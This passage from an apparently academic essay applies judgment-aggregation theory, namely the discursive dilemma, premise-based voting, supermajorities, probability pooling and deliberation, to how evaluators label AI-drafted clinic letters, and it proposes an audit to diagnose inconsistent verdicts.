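If one overseer judges all the premises and accepts what follows from his answers, there are no majorities to conflict, but the clinic loses whatever the other evaluators know. List distinguishes two requirements for a group's judgments, that they be consistent with each other and that they match the facts. A group can meet the first without the second. In one of List's examples, a medical panel calls a chemical safe however dangerous it is. The panel might never contradict itself, but nobody can learn from its verdicts whether the chemical is safe.

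Suppose a judge is right about each premise with probability *r*, independently of the others. He is right about all *k* premises with probability *r*ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as *k* grows. For judges who are each right about 90% of premises, ten premises give these results:

| Who judges the ten premises | Right about each premise | Right about all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overseer | 90% | 35% |
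| Three independent judges, with a majority vote on each premise | 97.2% | 75% |
| The same, if the judges' errors correlate at 0.39 | 94.4% | 56% |

The last row applies the correlation that Kohli measured among language models to the earlier model, in which judges sometimes share an answer. Even with that correlation, the panel does much better than the overseer, who would have to judge 94.4% of premises correctly to match it on his own.

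Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove a general version of this. They assume that evaluators are independent, equally competent and right more than half the time, whether a premise is true or false. Among all *unbiased* procedures, which don't favour "yes" over "no" on any premise, voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion is the most likely to get every answer right. Adopting one member's answers is also unbiased, so an overseer who is no better than the panel's members does worse than the panel.

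The proof starts from a case where every combination of true and false premises is equally likely beforehand, so the best guess is the combination that the evaluators' answers support most strongly. Because the answers are independent, that combination matches the majority answer on each premise. Hartmann and Sprenger also show that an unbiased procedure is equally reliable whatever the prior probabilities are, so the result holds in general.

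If the clinic cares only about whether it sends the right letters, the comparison is less one-sided. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, use the example of a university that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. A voter can correctly reject a candidate while being wrong about both. Voting on the conclusion benefits from such lucky mistakes, and it does better than voting on the premises when there are few voters, they aren't very competent, and few candidates deserve tenure. Applying their model to the clinic, with three independent judges, gives these chances of the right decision:

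| Each judge is right about a premise | Letters that meet each condition | One overseer | Panel votes on premises | Panel votes on conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 68.0% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 60% | 90% | 43.7% | 48.8% | 40.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 80% | 90% | 67.9% | 82.3% | 74.8% |

Voting on the premises beats the single overseer in every row. Voting on the conclusion does even better in the first row, but three quarters of the letters in that row have a fault, so the clinic could do better than any of these methods by never sending a letter.

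A clinic that trains a drafting system on its verdicts should also care about the reasons for them. If the clinic holds back an accurate letter as inaccurate, the system learns to change something that was right. Hartmann and Sprenger give similar cases. For example, a job applicant rejected for a mistaken reason can contest the committee's decision, even if she was unsuitable for another reason.

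These comparisons assume that the overseer judges each premise as accurately as a panel member would. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, suppose instead that people are less accurate when they judge two premises than when they judge only one. With two evaluators, it is then always best to give each of them one premise. With three, it is better to give two of them one premise each and the third both than to ask everyone about both, provided that someone who judges one premise is more accurate than a majority of three people who judge both. The best rule then always follows the evaluator who judged only that premise, so the third evaluator makes no difference.

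Terzopoulou and Endriss also calculated the best assignment for groups of five to fifteen evaluators at several levels of accuracy. In every case, more than half of the evaluators should judge only one premise. This supports dividing the work, as amplification does, rather than giving it all to one person. A divided panel also avoids the dilemma, as long as it derives the conclusion from the premises instead of asking evaluators about it separately.

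We can learn little about premise *q* from the accuracy figures if evaluators differ over how much weight an old request should have. List notes a similar complication in the French Assembly, where one premise was whether stability was desirable. On some views, such a claim has no truth for voters to track. A single overseer then imposes his own weighting on every patient, while a panel imposes one that a majority has to share. The overseer can recover some of the lost knowledge by consulting the other evaluators without giving them votes. He could accept the recurrence rate that one of them has checked and still make up his own mind about *q*. But nobody else could easily check how much notice he took of them.

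### Votes on complete sets of answers

Several evaluators can each answer every node in a tree of their own. If they then vote only on complete sets of answers, the winning set is as consistent as the evaluator who wrote it. However, the clinic needs several completed trees instead of one, and no evaluator can specialise.

Bovens and Rabinowicz considered a strict version of this method, which requires more than half of the evaluators to agree on one complete set. They counted every case without such a majority as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger think this makes the comparison with premise voting unfair, and let the most common set win instead, with a convention for breaking ties. They report that this is often only slightly less reliable than voting on the premises. That fits two premises better than ten. If the first evaluator's set wins when all three differ, the chances of getting every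 premise right are:

| Case | One evaluator | Three, most common set wins | Three, vote on each premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two premises, each judge 60% accurate | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| Two premises, each judge 90% accurate | 81% | 92% | 94% |
| Ten premises, each judge 90% accurate | 35% | 42% | 75% |

An evaluator who gets one of ten premises wrong submits an incorrect set, and his nine correct answers are not counted. Three evaluators who each make one mistake, on different premises, would get every premise right by voting on each one separately, but none of their complete sets is correct. A very large panel would overcome this, because the fully correct set is still the most common one, but the clinic would have to pay for a very large number of trees.

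Hartmann and Sprenger see one advantage in voting on whole sets of answers, which is that the winning set always has at least one supporter who can explain how its parts fit together. A premise-by-premise vote can produce a combination that very few members support, or none, as it did for the three workers who owned their company. If the clinic has to defend its decisions to patients in public, having such a supporter may be worth some loss of accuracy.

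### A shared manual

A manual shared by all evaluators doesn't need a rule for every premise to prevent the dilemma. With two premises, the dilemma requires dissent on both, so a rule that completely settles *p* is enough. For example, the manual could define a recurrence rate as out of date if it is more than five years old. Evaluators could all check this and still disagree about the patient's wishes. With ten premises, the clinic would need to settle enough of them that the dissent rates on the rest add up to one half or less.

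The cost is that evaluators who follow the same rule make the same mistake. Suppose three evaluators are each right about two thirds of premises, so that their majority is right 74% of the time. A manual settles 80% of questions and is right about 90% of those. The panel's accuracy rises to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.74 ≈ 87%.

That is a clear improvement, but adding evaluators can raise accuracy only to 92%, because they all follow the same rule and will all be wrong when it is. Without the manual, a large enough panel of independent evaluators would come close to 100%.

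A manual's mistakes also do more damage in training than unrelated mistakes by individual evaluators, which partly cancel out because they push the model in different directions. If the five-year rule is wrong for a rare cancer with few recent studies, the model will get the same wrong label every time that cancer comes up and will learn the mistake as part of the rule.

Somebody also has to write the manual. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method's developers described writing their list "in a fairly ad-hoc way". A list written by one author reflects one person's values. If a committee votes on the rules one at a time, its members can face the discursive dilemma while they write, as with the lookup table for HCH. Conitzer and colleagues also argue that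 feedback from diverse people makes it less likely that something important is missed, and replacing their judgment with a manual loses some of that benefit.

A manual can reintroduce the disagreement it was supposed to manage. In part of Constitutional AI, the model revises an answer repeatedly, each time using a principle drawn from a list. If the clinic's list included "answer the patient's question fully" and "respect his requests", a revision using the first principle might add the recurrence rate, and a revision using the second might remove it. The letter would then depend on which principle was used last. To avoid this, the manual has to specify how to weigh its principles against each other, which is what the evaluators disagreed about.

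### Probabilities in place of verdicts

Evaluators can report how likely each statement is instead of answering "yes" or "no", and the clinic can average these probabilities. If each evaluator's probabilities are coherent and their weight stays the same across questions, the averages are coherent too. A contradiction can arise only if someone rounds the averages to "yes" or "no".

But averages for the premises don't determine the average for the conclusion. Suppose two evaluators each treat *p* and *q* as independent:

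| Probabilities for *p* and *q* | Averages for *p* and *q* | Product of the averages | Average probability that both hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 90%; 50% and 50% | 70%, 70% | 49% | 53% |
| 90% and 50%; 50% and 90% | 70%, 70% | 49% | 45% |

A clinic that sends any letter that is more likely than not to be sound would send the first letter if it used the last column, but not if it multiplied the averages. In the first row, one evaluator is more optimistic about both premises. If the letter turned out to be accurate, that would support this evaluator and make *q* more likely, so the pooled premises are no longer independent. In the second row, each evaluator trusts a different premise, so learning that the letter was accurate would make *q* less likely. Pivato cites a proof that a weighted average always preserves independence only if it gives all the weight to a single person.

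A tree that sends *p* and *q* to different nodes can't calculate the last column, because no node reports on both premises together. If the nodes return 70% and 70%, the chance that both hold could be anything from 40% to 70%. With ten premises at 95% each, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from 50% to 95%, though multiplying gives about 60%.

The tree can close this gap by changing the second question. One node estimates how likely the letter is to be accurate, and the other estimates how likely it is to respect the man's wishes *if it is accurate*. Multiplying the two answers gives the chance that both hold. This works well for two premises. With ten, though, the node judging the last premise would have to suppose that the other nine hold and consider how they bear on its own question. That would mean reading much of the file, which the tree was meant to avoid.

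Pivato's main objection is that a probability doesn't show what information it is based on. In a clinical version of one of his examples, one evaluator has confirmed that the letter is accurate but hasn't looked into the patient's wishes, and another has confirmed that it respects those wishes but hasn't checked the facts. If each gives the unchecked premise an even chance, each puts the probability that the letter may go out at 50%. The average is also 50%, although together they have confirmed both premises. The tree does better than the average in this case because each evaluator judges only the premise he has checked.

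Evaluators don't always have to share everything they know. Pivato describes people who each measure the same quantity several times. If each person reports an average and the number of measurements behind it, the group can combine the reports as well as if it had all the raw data. So a node that estimates a recurrence rate from 40 patients should return the number of patients along with the rate. A judgment about how much an old request matters has no similar summary.

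A voting panel can preserve some of this information by reporting its vote counts. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, consider a version of premise-based voting that accounts for the size of each majority. A clinic using it could treat ten premises that each passed two to one differently from ten that passed unanimously.

### Supermajorities

A panel can also require more than a bare majority for each verdict. If a conclusion requires all *k* premises to hold, the panel never contradicts itself when every verdict, including a "no", needs the support of more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the evaluators. The share of evaluators plays the same role here as confidence did for the single judge with five premises, who never contradicted himself if he said yes only when he was more than five sixths sure.

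Support must exceed two thirds for two premises and ten elevenths, or about 90.9%, for ten. On a ten-premise letter, any panel of eleven or fewer would have to be unanimous, and a panel of twelve could tolerate one dissenter.

The panel will therefore leave many questions open. If three evaluators each independently accept 90% of premises, they are unanimous on all ten premises of a letter only about 4% of the time. They agree on whether to send it about 32% of the time, usually because they all want to hold it back. Unanimity is even rarer in larger groups. In an example from List, ten people who are each right 60% of the time would unanimously accept a true claim only 0.6% of the time. He names the UN Security Council as a body that requires this kind of consensus and often has to suspend judgment as a result.

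The clinic can't suspend judgment forever, because a man is waiting for a reply. If it holds back every letter that the panel leaves undecided, it gives each evaluator a veto. With three independent evaluators who are each 90% accurate, a sound letter with ten premises would go out 4% of the time, compared with 75% under a majority vote on each premise. This might be acceptable when one wrong approval would be a disaster, but routine letters would pile up.

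A supermajority rule also doesn't guarantee that the panel accepts what its answers imply. Suppose twelve evaluators judge ten premises, and any decision needs eleven votes. Ten evaluators each reject a different premise, and the other two accept them all. Every premise passes by eleven votes to one, but ten evaluators want to hold the letter back and two want to send it, so the panel accepts all the premises and reaches no verdict on the letter. List reports that a group can rule this out, while treating every question alike and never overruling a unanimous panel, only by giving its decisions to a fixed set of people, each with a veto. That set might be everyone or only one person.

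### Discussion before the vote

Slavkovik remarks that people outside the courts seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus, though not always by fair or democratic means. Full consensus isn't necessary, because majority voting gives consistent results if discussion brings the evaluators close enough that they line up in one order on every question. For the clinic's panel, one change of mind is enough. If Evaluator 2 shows Evaluator 3 that the recurrence rate is current, Evaluator 3 accepts both premises and the letter goes out. If he instead persuades Evaluator 3 that the old request still stands, the panel rejects *q* and holds the letter back. Both outcomes are consistent, but which one the panel reaches depends on who persuades whom, and about what.

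Discussion can also produce the dilemma. Suppose Evaluators 1 and 2 accept both premises at first and Evaluator 3 rejects both. The majority is consistent and would send the letter. In discussion, Evaluator 3 withdraws his objection about the patient's wishes but not the one about the recurrence rate. Meanwhile, his arguments convince Evaluator 2 that the old request still stands. Evaluators 2 and 3 have each moved towards the other's original view, but one now accepts only *p* and the other only *q*. This puts the panel in the dilemma.

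The evidence that discussion helps is limited. List finds some support for the idea in his work with Luskin and others on deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens answer questions before and after discussing an issue. That work concerns how people rank options, which is related to alignment but isn't the same as judging premises and a conclusion. The Estonian annotators, whose later scores agreed with each other more than with their own earlier ones, also seem to have converged, but on one scale rather than on several connected questions.

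Pivato describes a procedure in which everyone announces a probability, learns from the others' announcements, and announces again. In theory, repeating this should make their estimates converge. Suppose the two evaluators who had each confirmed one premise and given the letter a 50% chance follow this procedure. When the first says "50%", the second realises that the first found no fault, because otherwise he would have said zero. If each knows which premise the other was checking, both can conclude that the letter is sound.

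The procedure assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs and know what the others could have learned. Pivato calls the first assumption controversial, and observes that people who respect and trust each other often still disagree after ample dialogue. Copies of one person come closer to meeting it than strangers do, so exchanging estimates might work unusually well in HCH. But the exchange would only resolve differences in information, so it wouldn't help two copies who have read the same messages and weigh them differently. Pivato also mentions List's later result that restricting people to yes-or-no answers can seriously impede this kind of convergence.

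Agreement after a discussion may also be insincere. Terzopoulou and Endriss study evaluators who want to be seen agreeing with the group. If these evaluators don't know what the others will say, they have no reason to lie, because an honest answer is their best guess at the group's answer. Once they know the others' answers, they can do better by copying them. The clinic should therefore record each evaluator's answers before and after the discussion. If a panel stops disagreeing as soon as its members see each other's answers, their agreement is weak evidence that anyone found a better argument.

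### An audit

The clinic shouldn't choose a remedy until it knows what caused the problem. A record of yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to sending could come from the dilemma, from evaluators who contradict themselves, or from evaluators who don't accept the rule that both conditions are necessary and together sufficient. The clinic can tell these apart by auditing a sample of letters.

Each evaluator reads the whole file and answers every question in one sitting, without seeing the others' answers. The questions are *p*, *q*, "send?" and one about the rule: "For this letter, do accuracy and respect for the patient's wishes settle whether it may go out?" Some weeks later, the evaluators judge the same letters again, with names and small details changed and new letters mixed in. If the evaluator is a model, a fresh call is enough for the second sitting.

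The answers in this table are invented. Each entry gives one evaluator's answers to *p*, *q*, the rule and "send?", in that order, with Y for yes and N for no.

| Letter | Sitting | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Majority on *p*, *q*, "send?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | First | Y Y Y Y | Y N Y N | N Y Y N | Y Y N |
| A | Second | Y Y Y Y | Y N Y N | N Y Y N | Y Y N |
| B | First | Y Y Y N | Y Y Y N | N Y Y N | Y Y N |
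| B | Second | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | N Y Y N | Y Y Y |
| C | First | Y Y N N | Y Y N N | Y Y Y Y | Y Y N |
| C | Second | Y Y N N | Y Y N N | Y Y Y Y | Y Y N |
| D | First | Y Y Y Y | Y N Y N | N Y Y N | Y Y N |
| D | Second | Y N Y N | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y |

The last column is the same for all four letters at the first sitting, so a clinic that kept only the majorities couldn't tell the letters apart.

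Letter A is a discursive dilemma. Every evaluator accepts and follows the rule, but they reject different premises, and each gives the same answers weeks later. More care from each evaluator wouldn't help. The clinic has to decide whose judgment counts on each premise or give the evaluators a reason to change their minds.

Evaluators 1 and 2 give incoherent answers on **Letter B**. They accept both premises and the rule but refuse to send the letter. At the second sitting they notice what their answers imply, and the conflict disappears. Neither a different way of counting votes nor putting one of them in sole charge would have fixed their first answers. The clinic could show evaluators what follows from their premises and ask them to reconsider before they submit.

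In **Letter C** the evaluators dispute the rule. Evaluators 1 and 2 think the letter is accurate and respectful but should wait, perhaps because the patient is seeing his doctor tomorrow. They are consistent, because they deny that the two conditions are enough. List's 2002 paper on alignment contains a similar evaluator, who can consistently accept a conclusion and reject one of its premises because he also rejects the rule that connects them. The clinic should discuss adding a third premise about timing. It should count a rule as disputed only when an evaluator's decision departs from it, since someone can think a rule incomplete and still agree with its result for a particular letter.

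At the first sitting, **Letter D** looks exactly like Letter A. All three evaluators are consistent both times, but they all change their answers, and the conflict is gone at the second sitting. With only two sittings, the clinic can't tell whether they reconsidered or were guessing. A third sitting would help, and so would having the evaluators briefly note their reasons each time. The notes would also show when two evaluators have the same objection but record it under different premises, so that the separate votes on *p* and *q* hide their agreement.

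With real letters, one evaluator may contradict himself while the other two genuinely disagree. The clinic can then ask him to reconcile his answers, and recount the votes once he has. It shouldn't reconcile them for him, because he might give up either a premise or his refusal to send the letter.

Answering every question in one sitting encourages evaluators to make their answers fit together, and may lead them to judge each premise from an overall impression of the letter. Both effects could make the audit look better than the clinic's ordinary scheme, in which separate evaluators or model calls answer separate questions. The clinic should therefore run the same letters through the ordinary scheme too. If each evaluator is consistent in one sitting and their answers are similar, but the scheme's separate answers conflict, the way the scheme divides the questions is probably at fault.

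With two premises, a hundred letters, three evaluators and two sittings, the audit produces 2,400 answers. If the dilemma affects 3.9% of letters, as in the earlier model with three evaluators who each accept 90% of premises, the audit has about a 2% chance of finding no cases. With fifty letters, the chance is about 14%. If the clinic finds no cases in a hundred letters, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or thirty dilemmas a week if it handles a thousand letters a week.
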